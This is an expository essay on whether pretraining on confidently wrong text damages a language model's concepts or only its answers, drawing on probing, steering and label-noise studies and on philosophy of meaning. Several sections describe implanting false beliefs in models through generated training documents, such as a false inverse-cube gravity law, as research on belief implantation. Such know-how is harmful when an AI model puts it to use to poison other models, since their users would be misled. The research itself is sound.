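# Does pretraining on confidently wrong reasoning corrupt a model's concepts or only its conclusions?

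## Concepts, conclusions and endorsement in a language model

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, called its training corpus. A typical corpus consists mostly of web pages, books, computer code and scientific papers, and much of this material is wrong, including refuted studies, superseded science and confident but bad arguments. After training on many confident arguments for a false claim, a model might understand the subject less well, might understand it as well as before but give a false answer, or might only have learned to write like the people who argue that way. A single wrong answer is compatible with all three, so researchers need finer tests, and some vocabulary, to say what bad text does to a model.

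### What next-token prediction rewards

Language models work with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a passage, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) uses the example "New Orleans is in", after which a good model gives "Louisiana" a high probability and "aardvark" a very low one. Training slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to raise the probability it gives to the token that actually came next in a real passage. To write text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

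Training pushes down a quantity called the loss. For one token the loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a corpus contains many passages that ask whether a heavier stone falls faster in a vacuum, and that the next token is "Yes" in a fraction $q$ of them and "No" in the rest. A model that gives "Yes" the probability $p$ has an average loss of

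$$L(p) = -q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p=q$. If nine writers in ten are mistaken, the best prediction for "Yes" is 0.9. The behaviour of stones appears nowhere in the formula.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls the result an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that the training objective rewards because it has high likelihood on the training distribution. The benchmark contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception. The best version of GPT-3, then a leading model, answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones of the same family. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. These models are old, but the training objective still rewards imitative falsehoods.

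Models also give wrong answers for reasons other than false training text. GPT-3 failed to multiply 1241 by 123 because it had not learned multiplication well enough, not because of a popular misconception. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that the pretraining objective would produce errors even if the corpus contained none. For example, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the corpus, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. An experimenter therefore needs a comparison model that never saw the false text to attribute a falsehood to it.

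The training objective implies less about belief than people often suppose. *AI Deception* (2023) points out that predicting how a text will continue is a different goal from modelling the world accurately. Herrmann and Levinstein think it is a mistake to infer from this, as some sceptics do, that a text predictor cannot track truth at all, because a system's goal does not settle how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some domains. A network might likewise predict physics textbooks by computing some physics.

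A model might also predict the answers by working out who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and notes that inferring the persona can make the speaker's text easier to predict. In the stones example, a model that always gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of about 0.33 (in natural logarithms). If the style of each page reveals whether its author is one of the nine who are mistaken or the one who is correct, a model that uses the style can bring the loss close to zero. That model has learned both answers and which kind of author gives each. The objective has rewarded it for reproducing the false sentence on the mistaken authors' pages, but this doesn't settle whether it also treats the sentence as true.

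### Pretraining, fine-tuning and post-training

*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six openly released models, describes the stages of training. The developers pretrained their largest model by next-token prediction on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. They then continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, a stage they call mid-training. Post-training began with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a verifier scores the outcomes and training reinforces what succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning followed, in which the model learns from demonstrations. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model, and post-training turns it into an assistant.

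Fine-tuning means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of text. It takes a tiny fraction of the compute that pretraining does, so many experimenters fine-tune a finished model on the bad text and study the result. Cloud and Slocum (2025), in *narrow finetuning is different*, give reasons to doubt that such results carry over to pretraining. The loss on narrow text leaves out most of the model's behaviour, so odd behaviour can appear that a broad corpus would have prevented. The subject of the narrow text can also become too prominent inside the model. When Slocum fine-tuned models on false facts, the models brought them up in barely related conversations, and colleagues who decoded the internal activations found traces of the facts before anyone had asked about them. Mixing generic text into the training data made the facts less prominent while the models still asserted them.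 Cloud and Slocum also suspect that what a model learns from narrow fine-tuning survives changes of context less well.

Of these distortions, excessive prominence exaggerates an effect and fragility hides it. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) also cites two studies in which behaviours from pretraining were harder to remove by post-training than the reverse. Fine-tuning results still have some value. Cloud and Slocum grant that a well-understood mechanism can justify extrapolating from them, and that the post-training of commercial models is much narrower than pretraining.

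Post-training can also change what an experimenter can learn from a model. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) studied whether models are calibrated, meaning that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped them by meaning (so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer) and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but instruction-tuning by reinforcement learning systematically broke this calibration. A finished assistant's confidence is therefore poor evidence of what it learned in pretraining.

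### Three terms and what they exclude

A model's *concept* of a subject is what it must represent to tell cases apart and draw inferences about that subject, regardless of what it asserts about it. The concept of free fall, for example, involves distinguishing mass from weight and a vacuum from air. A *conclusion* is a claim or answer the model produces, such as "the heavier stone lands first". A model *endorses* a claim when it asserts it by default and relies on it in other tasks, rather than only being able to state or predict it. Some philosophers doubt that concepts and claims can be separated this cleanly.

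Endorsement resembles belief but has weaker requirements. *Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a representation is a belief only if truth is its standard of correctness, and leaves open whether any state of a language model meets the requirements for belief. Endorsement requires only a stable pattern of behaviour across tasks. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, looked for such a pattern in three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, playing the deduction game Werewolf and forecasting social science experiments. For each of 500 cases per setting, they gave each model 16 different requests, some for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. The predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly about 80 to 95% of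 the time for the most capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This matters for pretraining experiments, which usually have to use small models, because a small model may have no settled endorsement for bad text to change.

Memorised wording is one of three things that are easy to confuse with endorsement. *Observations on teaching first-year physics* describes students who know they should say that a stone and a cannonball land at the same time. Given an unfamiliar problem about discs and spheres rolling down a slope, some of them reasoned from the idea that heavier objects fall faster, which contradicts the sentence they had rehearsed.

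A model can also state a claim without endorsing it when it is imitating someone. It can write a persuasive speech for a flat-earther because it has learned how flat-earthers write. Something similar happens when the prompt supplies the claim. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that when an ordinary model went along with a false fact in its instructions, it almost always named the instructions as the source. They scored such answers as failures to believe, which fits the definition of endorsement used here.

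The last is a calibrated probability. In the example above, the 0.9 for "Yes" is perfectly calibrated to the corpus, but it is badly wrong about stones. It is also the probability of one token in one context, so it doesn't show whether the model would use the claim to design a drop tower.

### Heavier bodies fall faster: one claim through every test

According to *Falling Bodies*, Aristotle concluded before 300 BC that heavy bodies fall faster than light ones, and Galileo replied in the 1600s that they fall at the same rate. But *Aristotle's Physics* (2013) shows that Aristotle was right about bodies falling through air or water. If two heavy balls with the same shape but different weights are dropped from an aeroplane, the heavier one falls faster. For the claim that heavier bodies fall faster to be false, it has to be about bodies falling in a vacuum.

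Suppose a developer adds many thousands of documents to a pretraining corpus, each deriving with full confidence that a 10-kilogram ball in a vacuum accelerates ten times as fast as a 1-kilogram ball. Each document argues that gravity pulls ten times harder on the heavier ball, that a larger force produces a larger acceleration, and that the heavier ball therefore accelerates ten times as fast. The first step is correct. The second leaves out that acceleration is force divided by mass, and the mass is ten times larger too, so $a = mg/m = g$ for both balls. The derivation uses force correctly but omits inertia, the resistance of a mass to being accelerated. If the documents damage a concept, inertia is the one to test. The developer also trains a twin model on the same corpus without these documents.

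**The default answer** is the one a model gives when the experimenter asks which ball lands first, in many phrasings, without assigning a role or supplying a premise. It is simple to measure in an assistant. A base model has no fixed speaker, so the prompt's style partly determines who seems to be answering, and the experimenter should try several neutral formats.

**Reasoning from the claim and from its denial.** One prompt stipulates that acceleration is proportional to weight and that a light ball takes one second to reach the ground. The model must work out how long a ball ten times as heavy takes to fall from the same height. The answer is about 0.32 seconds, because fall time is inversely proportional to the square root of acceleration. A second prompt stipulates that all bodies fall alike, which makes the answer one second. The model doesn't have to judge which stipulation is true,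 so the pair tests its grasp of the concept without testing what it endorses. Galileo's puzzle is a harder version. If heavier bodies fall faster, a light stone tied to a heavy one should slow it down, but the two together are heavier and so should fall faster than the heavy stone alone.

**Distant tasks.** *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) measures how deeply a model holds an implanted claim. In one test, it trained a model on the falsehood that cakes bake at 450°F and asked it to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. For the false claim that heavier bodies fall faster, one can ask whether a pendulum with a heavier bob swings faster, or whether an astronaut floating beside a much heavier space station will drift away from it. A model that relies on the claim should answer yes to both. To check for damage, one can ask which speeds up more if two people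 push an empty cart and a loaded one with equal force. Nothing is falling, and the false claim does not give a wrong answer. A model that gets this wrong when its twin gets it right has probably lost some of its grasp of inertia.

As a model reads a sentence, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe is a simple classifier that takes such a list $h$ and computes, for example, the probability $\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$ that the sentence is true, where $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers fit $w$ and $b$ on sentences with known labels and then test the probe on new ones. In the falling-bodies experiment, one probe fitted on unrelated facts could classify "the heavier ball lands first" as true or false. Other probes could check whether the activations still distinguish a vacuum from air, or mass from weight.

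A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. *What do your logits know?* (2026) stresses this point, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, also urges caution about what the presence of information implies. It is also not always clear which information a probe has found. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined truth probes that had scored over 80% on common facts, and accuracy fell to between 40 and 60% once the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tried eight earlier probes on models that were playing a role, and many failed.

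The most relevant result for an Aristotelian corpus comes from *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), which studies claims that people of a past era believed. The direction in the activations that separates those claims from ones the era regarded as false is almost at right angles to the direction for truth. So a network can represent "people once believed this" separately from "this is true". The paper also warns that truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a sentence is.

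Steering tests whether a model uses a direction in its activations. The experimenter adds the direction $v$ while the model runs, replacing $h$ with $h+\alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) took directions for character traits from early pretraining checkpoints and found that they still changed the behaviour of the finished, post-trained model. If steering along a supposed truth direction changes the answers about both the balls and the pendulum, the direction can at least influence both. But a strong push can put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, so steering is better evidence of what a direction can do than of what it ordinarily does.

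**Retraining.** Finally, the experimenter fine-tunes the model only on a few correct examples about falling balls and counts how many it takes to restore the correct answer. Whether the model's other answers recover is more informative than this count. If it also corrects its answers about the pendulum and the astronaut, it had kept the physics and only needed a different conclusion. If it corrects the ball answer but still gets the cart wrong, the examples have changed one answer without repairing the gap in its physics. Slow recovery alone proves little, because the effects of pretraining can be hard to undo.

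The table sets out the results that would point to each outcome, always in comparison with the twin.

| Test | Damaged concept | Changed conclusion, with endorsement | Mere imitation | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer | Unstable, or wrong | "The heavier ball" | "Together"; "the heavier" only in an Aristotelian's voice | "Together"; no better than the twin at the Aristotelian's voice |
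| Claim and denial as premises | Fails at one or both | Correct on both | Correct on both | Correct on both |
| Distant tasks | Cart answer wrong | Pendulum and astronaut wrong, cart right | All right outside the role | All right |
| Probes | Mass and weight harder to separate | Concepts intact; false claim classed as true | False claim classed as false; the type of speaker also readable | Same as the twin |
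| Brief retraining on balls | Cart answer stays wrong | Everything recovers | Nothing to reverse | Nothing to reverse |

A model that says "the heavier ball" when asked directly, but treats the pendulum and the astronaut correctly, fits neither column. Its conclusion has changed, but it doesn't endorse the new one. This is the reverse of the students' case, in which they rehearsed a correct sentence without endorsing it.

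Real models produce such mixtures. The nearest case to the falling bodies comes from Slocum and colleagues, who fine-tuned a finished assistant on generated documents asserting that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it actually follows an inverse square law). The model used the false law when it solved physics problems, but when asked to criticise a text that stated the law, it identified the law as false. Probes could also distinguish most of the falsehoods implanted in the study from true statements, though the researchers caution that this difference in representation may reflect how the training documents were written rather than disbelief. By the definition above, the model endorsed the false law to a considerable degree, but it still had enough of the right physics to find the mistake.

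## Can a concept be learned apart from the claims made with it?

The assistant that Slocum and colleagues trained on a false law of gravity could still find the mistake in a text that stated it. But it had learned correct physics in pretraining and met the false law only later, in fine-tuning. It is less obvious that a model could learn sound concepts from the same texts that misuse them. The argument that it could has three premises:

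1. To predict text about a subject well, a model has to represent the subject.
2. The same representation serves texts that assert opposite things about the subject.
3. The context shows what sort of person is writing, so the model can tie an assertion to its speaker.

If all three hold, a model can learn from confident Aristotelian writing what weight and a vacuum are, and that Aristotelians expect the heavier of two balls to land first, without coming to give that answer itself. The argument shows only that this can happen, not what the model will answer when nobody has specified a speaker.

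### Does prediction require a representation of the subject?

In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) considers a text presenting the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. Hardly any such texts exist, so a model can't continue one from memory. It will do better if it can estimate what else a person with this belief would believe. Andreas also reviews an experiment in which two pretrained models were given text adventures and laboratory instructions. Linear probes could recover the state of objects, such as whether a beaker was full, with up to 97% accuracy, even when the text only implied it. After the experimenters edited the activations to represent a beaker as empty, the models never wrote an instruction to pour it out.

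Surface patterns can still account for much of what a model writes. In another example, a story said that someone never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, and a version of GPT-3 continued it by adding that she always made it for them in childhood. The sentences are fluent, but they can't both be true. Andreas grants that a purely syntactic model might yet explain results like the beaker experiment.

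How much a model has to represent depends on how much the texts vary. If a corpus contains one bad derivation about falling balls, copied ten thousand times, the model can memorize it. If every copy has different weights and heights, the model can predict the numbers only by computing them with the false rule, which doesn't use inertia. The first premise therefore covers only the concepts that the reasoning in the texts uses. The model would have to learn about inertia from other texts, such as descriptions of loaded lorries that are slow to stop. A broad pretraining corpus has many of these, but a narrow fine-tuning set may have none.

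### Can one representation serve opposite claims?

Product reviews are a simple case because people who disagree about a product are still describing the same thing. Andreas describes a network that other researchers had trained from scratch on 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single unit predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write praise or complaints, sometimes while staying on the same topic, such as a pair of trousers. The network could therefore use most of what it had learned about trousers in both positive and negative reviews.

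In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers from scratch on equations written by invented agents. Each operator had a true reading and a false one. If these were addition and subtraction, for example, applying the operator to 3 and 2 would give a true answer of 5 and a false answer of 1. Truthful agents used the true reading at least 80% of the time, and untruthful agents used it at most 20% of the time. The researchers then gave the model an operator that certain agents had never used in training, and fitted probes to its activations just before the answer. One probe recovered the true answer with 92 to 100% accuracy, depending on the agent, and another recovered the false answer with 79 to 96% accuracy. Probes for an unrelated operation scored below 50%. Joshi and colleagues conclude that the model computes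 both answers and then outputs the one that fits the agent.

This shows that a model can learn contradictory answers from one corpus and keep both, but not that the answers share a concept. Addition and subtraction are different functions, and the model may have learned two meanings for one symbol and used the agent's name to choose between them.

Some philosophers would say the same of Aristotle and Galileo. According to meaning holism, a word's meaning depends on its place in a whole system of beliefs, so a concept consists partly of the inferences that people draw with it. *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) supplied much of the reasoning behind this view. Quine argues that the truth of a single sentence can't be divided into a linguistic part and a factual part, even though it depends on both language and fact. For example, "Brutus killed Caesar" would be false if history had gone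 differently, but also if "killed" meant "begat". In Quine's view, we test our beliefs against experience as a whole, and when we revise one we have to revise others.

Thomas Kuhn applied a similar idea to the history of science. *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974) quotes him as saying that words such as "force" and "mass" subtly change their meaning from one theory to the next. If so, an Aristotelian has a different concept of weight from ours, rather than our concept plus one mistake about it. A model that learned from Aristotelian texts would learn that different concept, and it would make little sense to ask whether the texts had changed its concept or only its conclusion.

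Davidson rejects wholly different conceptual schemes but agrees that belief and meaning are hard to separate. Suppose a ketch sails past and your friend admires the "yawl". Your friend may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If your friend had a good view, the second explanation is more plausible. We have to work out beliefs and meanings together, and Davidson thinks no principle or evidence can force us to attribute a difference to one rather than the other. But we can make sense of a disagreement only against a background of agreement, which supports the separation argument. If a model is wrong about falling balls but agrees with us about nearly everything else, including carts and pendulums, the natural interpretation is that it has our concepts and a false conclusion. That interpretation becomes less natural as the disagreement spreads.

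Kitcher gave a more direct reply to Kuhn in 1978 and restated it in *Genes* (1982). Its best-known application is to phlogiston, a substance that eighteenth-century chemists believed burning bodies give off. Joseph Priestley heated a calx (what we would call an oxide) of mercury, collected a gas in which candles burned brightly, and called it "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. Phlogiston doesn't exist, so the phrase fits nothing as a description, but the gas Priestley collected was oxygen.

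On Kitcher's account, different uses of the same word can refer in different ways. Each use goes back to an initiating event, in which someone either was in causal contact with a thing or meant to pick out whatever fits a description. When Priestley describes breathing "dephlogisticated air", the phrase refers to oxygen. When it means only "air from which the substance emitted in burning has gone", it refers to nothing. The concept changes when people start or stop accepting certain events as ways to fix the reference. Chemists can disagree about almost everything and still talk about the same gas, as long as the disputed beliefs don't fix the reference.

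Priestley believed in phlogiston but could evidently describe a theory without it. In an extract on the page *Joseph Priestley (1733-1804)*, he states both theories in largely the same vocabulary. In one, a metal is a compound of phlogiston and a calx, while in the other it is a simple substance that becomes a calx by absorbing pure air.

Kitcher's reply has two limits. First, it depends on sorting the uses of a term that refer from those that do not, and philosophers dispute whether there is a principled way to do this. Second, two people can refer to the same gas and still reason about it differently. The reply therefore better supports separating claims from the ability to tell cases apart than from the ability to draw inferences. For inferences, the separation argument has to rely on the difference between working out what follows from a claim and asserting it. This distinction may not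 be sharp, as Quine would insist, but an experimenter can still count how many inferences a model retains.

Some evidence also comes from the internal representations of large models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) replayed ready-made conversations to Gemma 3, a finished assistant, without training it further. In one conversation, the assistant endorses the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy fell from 78% to zero on questions related to that conversation, but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A probe for factuality still classified the general facts correctly, but it now classed the false answers about chakras as factual. When the model read a debate between two AIs about whether they were conscious, its representations flipped back and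 forth each time the speaker changed.

The stability of the general facts suggests that the model's representations are mostly shared across speakers and differ on a limited set of claims. But the flip occurred along the factuality direction itself, so the model had no internal label for truth that stayed the same whoever was speaking. This is hard to reconcile with *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, which found that models represent what an era believed separately from what is true. The kind of role may matter, since Lampinen and colleagues found much weaker shifts after science fiction stories that were clearly labelled as fiction.

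### Does the context show who is speaking?

Andreas tested whether a network can identify an unnamed speaker, using an imaginary encyclopedia of 10,000 articles. Each article contained ten statements by one anonymous author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed another, and O-type authors believed both sets, including the contradictions. After a network was trained from scratch on these articles, its activations at the fifth token revealed the author's type with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's internal state to the average for A-type articles, it wrote like an A-type author 89% of the time.

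Andreas concludes that we should not expect a network that models authors to have beliefs as a whole, because the beliefs belong only to those authors. A base model may therefore endorse no claims until post-training gives it a fixed speaker.

Larger models also adjust their claims to the speaker. Andreas gave GPT-3 a story in which Pat, a physicist, watches a bowling ball and a leaf fall in a vacuum chamber. The model continued that Pat expects them to fall at the same rate. When the story said that Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model wrote that Pat expects the ball to land first, and added that this is incorrect. The same thing happens with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. About 38% of the answers were truthful with an ordinary prompt, 58% with the best prompt, which attributed the answers to a careful Professor Smith, and below 20% with a prompt full of conspiracy theories.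 Neither of the last two prompts contained information about the test questions.

Joshi and colleagues explain such results by supposing that truthful writers share recognisable features, such as a formal style. A model can then group these writers into a truthful persona and use it on subjects where it has no other sign of who is right. To test this, they fine-tuned the assistant Alpaca on true answers to some TruthfulQA questions. Its rate of truthful answers on 164 other questions rose from 39% to 74%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced the rate to 10%, and fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't improve it. The test questions shared no facts with the training questions, so the model had not simply learned the answers.

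The model may have learned something shallower than a truthful persona. Many TruthfulQA questions rest on a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful fine-tuning raised the score only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, while untruthful fine-tuning lowered it to 31%. The results are therefore stronger evidence that a model can adopt an untruthful manner across subjects than a truthful one.

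The features that mark a trustworthy speaker can also mislead. *Formality is Favored* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2024) found that pretrained models trained on conflicting facts learned faster from formal text with few spelling errors. Its analysis suggests that models favour these features because text that has them tends to agree with most of the other data. Changing how well a feature predicted agreement could create or erase the preference. But a refuted paper is usually as formal as a sound one. In *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026), 13 models given conflicting claims in the prompt preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

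Some texts carry no mark of their speaker at all. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a model can then use the statements themselves, provided that false statements tend to occur together. Each of their training examples contained two facts, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. With probability $\rho$ both were correct, and otherwise random answers replaced both. A model that has memorised the facts can check the first one. If it is correct, the model can be sure of the second, and if not, it should spread its probability over all the possible answers. When there are many possible answers, this lowers the loss on the second fact by

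$$H(\rho)=-\rho\log\rho-(1-\rho)\log(1-\rho).$$

The saving (in natural logarithms) is 0.69 when half the examples are true and 0.056 when 99% are. Even with the smaller saving, a one-layer network trained from scratch with $\rho=0.99$ memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, and after about 7,500 its activations also separated true examples from false ones.

The pretrained model Llama 3 8B behaved accordingly. After two false sentences, it gave the correct ending of a third less than a quarter of the probability it gave after two true ones. The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues found that events labeled "certainly false" appeared together in news articles about twice as often as chance would predict. But the label marks events that did not happen, so an accurate report that a strike was called off counts as false.

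### If every "France" became "Japan"

Suppose someone replaces every "France" in a corpus with "Japan" before training. The model will complete "The capital of Japan is" with "Paris". Has it acquired a false belief about Japan, or does it only use the word "Japan" to mean France?

The answer is clearest if the person also replaces every "Japan" with "France". Let $s$ be the operation that swaps the two words, and let $p(x)$ be the probability that a model trained on the original corpus gives to a text $x$. Define a second model by $p'(x)=p(s(x))$. It gives each altered text $s(x)$ the probability $p(s(s(x)))=p(x)$, so its loss on the altered corpus is the same as the first model's loss on the original. If each name is a single token, exchanging the parameters that belong to the two names turns the first model into the second. The second model therefore represents everything the first did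 about either country, but under the other name.

The concept is intact, but a user who asks for the capital of Japan will still get a conclusion that is false as the user understands it. In Kitcher's terms, the sentences about Paris trace back to people who had dealings with France, while the user means to use "Japan" as other English speakers do.

If the person replaces only "France", the pages about the real Japan remain and "Japan" becomes ambiguous, as "Georgia" is in English. A model can often tell which country a page is about from other words, such as "yen" or "Seine", but a bare question about the capital contains few such clues. If the person changes only one page in ten, "France" still appears with most of the facts about France, and the altered pages contradict the others. The altered pages are then more naturally interpreted as false claims about Japan.

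A model that says the capital of Japan is Paris may have learned to call France "Japan", or it may have learned a false claim about Japan. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by asking it how to get from Madrid to the capital of Japan. If it has only renamed France, it will suggest a train to the north-east. If it still says the capital is Paris but recommends a long flight to Asia, it has learned a false claim about Japan. The result should depend on how consistently the training text makes the substitution, which experimenters can vary and measure.

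### When every text is wrong

A model could be trained on chemistry texts from the 1770s in which every author explains burning by phlogiston. Models trained only on old texts come close to this. Many of the authors' observations are right even though their explanations are wrong. To predict their reports, the model has to learn how to make dephlogisticated air, their name for oxygen, and what it does to a candle, and so how to tell oxygen from ordinary air. As Kitcher points out, a whole community can hold a false belief about something and still refer to it.

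Better prediction would not necessarily lead the model to the true theory. According to *The Hidden History of Phlogiston*, Kitcher and other well-informed commentators accept that the phlogiston theory and Lavoisier's oxygen theory at first fitted the evidence about equally well. Kitcher holds that phlogiston theories could not account for new evidence from the 1780s. Before then, learning the phlogiston theory would have helped a model predict these texts, because their authors used it to decide what to write next.

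The model would also have no dissenting speaker to associate with the opposite claim. Joshi and colleagues do not expect their truthful persona to help on topics where the training data contain no true statements. Similarly, Ravfogel and colleagues found that their fully trainable networks never learned to separate true from false when every training example was consistent ($\rho=1$). "True" in their experiments only means "usual for this subject", so a unanimous error would count as true. A model trained on the phlogiston corpus would therefore probably endorse the theory, while its grasp of the subject would be as good as the observations allowed.

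Texts that left out a distinction altogether would be worse. If no page in a corpus distinguished mass from weight, directly or through its examples, nothing in training would lead the model to represent the difference. Calling the concept damaged would be odd, though, since the model would never have had it.

### What the two views predict

Davidson's argument is about how we interpret speakers, so no experiment on a neural network could refute it. Holism becomes testable if we take it to mean that whatever stores a model's claims about a subject also does its reasoning about that subject. Training the model on false claims should then change its reasoning as well as its claims.

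The two views disagree about which errors do the most harm to a model's concepts. If concepts and claims are separable, scattered mistakes should do more harm than a consistent false theory. Scattered mistakes follow no rule and can't be predicted from the type of speaker, so they only make the subject harder to learn, while a consistent theory still requires the model to draw many of the right distinctions. A holist should expect the consistent false theory to do more harm, because it gives the words new roles, while scattered falsehoods leave most of the system of beliefs in place.

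They also disagree about the results to expect from two of the tests proposed for the falling bodies. If the separation view is right, a model that has learned a false theory should still reason as well as its twin from the assumption that the theory is false, and should recover fully after brief retraining. A holist should expect the model to fall short on both tests, because both require the inferences that the false texts replaced.

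If the separation view is right, labelling the false texts with their source, or adding authors who disagree, should make the model less likely to endorse the claim without affecting its grasp of the subject. The model should also be more likely to endorse the claim after narrow fine-tuning on these texts in a single voice than after pretraining on a varied corpus that includes them. A holist could accept both predictions by saying the model learns a separate concept for each type of speaker. To test this, one could teach the model a new, undisputed fact about the gas, such as its density, only in the voice of a phlogiston chemist. If the model uses one concept for both phlogiston and modern chemists, it should also be able to use the fact when writing about oxygen as a modern chemist.

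## Scattered errors and consistent errors

To test whether scattered mistakes or a consistent false theory does more harm to a model's concepts, experimenters need training sets with the same amount of error but a different structure. A *random error* is a wrong answer that nobody could predict from the problem, because the experimenter draws each one separately. A *coherent error* is a wrong answer that comes from applying one false rule throughout. A student who slips at a different step in each exercise makes something like random errors, while a student who always expands $a(b+c)$ as $ab+c$ makes coherent ones.

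### How networks cope with random errors

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained image-recognition networks from scratch on pictures whose labels were mostly unreliable. When they added 100 randomly labelled handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, the best network still identified 91% of new digits. With ten random labels for each correct one, a network sorted small photographs into ten classes with 85% accuracy. Larger networks generally tolerated more noise.

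The likely explanation is that random labels cancel out. During training, each example shifts the network's parameters. Randomly chosen wrong labels shift them in conflicting directions, while correct labels shift them consistently, so a small signal survives when training averages over many examples. In the digit experiment, some random labels were right by chance, so about 10.9% of the labels on a given digit were correct and 9.9% named each of the nine wrong digits. That difference of one percentage point was enough for the network to learn the correct labels.

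A classifier can show this tolerance without any preference for the truth, just by copying the label frequencies. It outputs the label with the highest probability, so it would get every digit right while giving the correct one a probability of only 10.9%. If it instead sampled its answers from the same probabilities, as language models often do, it would be wrong 89% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues also made some false labels more common than others, using 20 noisy labels for each clean one. The total amount of error mattered less than how frequent any single false label was compared with the correct one. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the most common false label was almost as frequent as the correct label.

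The networks still needed more correct examples to overcome random errors. A network needed about 2,000 correctly labelled digits to reach 90% accuracy when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Errors on irrelevant material did less damage. Accuracy fell only about half as much when the mislabelled photographs came from a different collection, and mislabelled images of pure static had no noticeable effect.

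A network can also learn a rule and memorise exceptions to it at the same time. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained small networks from scratch on addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, so that 90 + 10 gives 3. In their main example, the training set contained half of all possible sums, and 35% of its answers were random. The network reproduced nearly all the training answers, including the wrong ones, and solved nearly all the sums it had never seen.

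Different neurons did the two jobs. In the neurons that carried out the addition, the weights rose and fell regularly with the input number, like a cosine wave. To find these neurons, the researchers broke each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies, with strengths $\tilde u_f$, and computed

$$\mathrm{IPR}=\frac{\sum_f|\tilde u_f|^4}{\left(\sum_f|\tilde u_f|^2\right)^2}.$$

This score, the inverse participation ratio, is high when a few frequencies dominate and low when the strengths are evenly spread. Deleting the lowest-scoring neurons erased the memorised errors but left the model's ability to add intact, while deleting the highest-scoring neurons did the opposite.

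Doshi and colleagues also prevented the memorisation with weight decay, a common technique that shrinks a network's parameters during training. At a suitable strength, the network gave correct answers even to sums it had seen only with wrong answers. Its accuracy therefore stayed near 65% on the training set but reached 100% on new sums. When the training set was too small or too corrupted, however, the network memorised all of it and learned no rule.

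These results fit the view that random mistakes mainly make a subject harder to learn, but they don't show what a consistent error would do. A network can learn a consistent error as a rule, but it can only store random wrong sums as exceptions, because one doesn't help predict another.

### One problem, two solutions

Krestnikov (2026) makes the most direct comparison in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*. In the main experiments, Krestnikov trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The models had 3.5 to 86 million parameters. The training data contained nothing else, so the experiments resemble pretraining in their objective but not in the breadth of their text.

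One example problem is to simplify $3(2x+5)-4x$. The correct solution expands the bracket to get $6x+15-4x$ and ends with $2x+15$. In the random version, one step contains an arbitrary but plausible error, so the answer might be $2x+11$. In the coherent version, every problem of this type follows the same false rule. If the rule is $a(b+c)=ab+c$, the expanded bracket becomes $6x+5$ and the answer becomes $2x+5$.

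Correct and incorrect solutions are equally common, and nothing in the text marks which ones are correct. If a model favours the correct ones, the cause must be something in the solutions themselves or in how the network learns.

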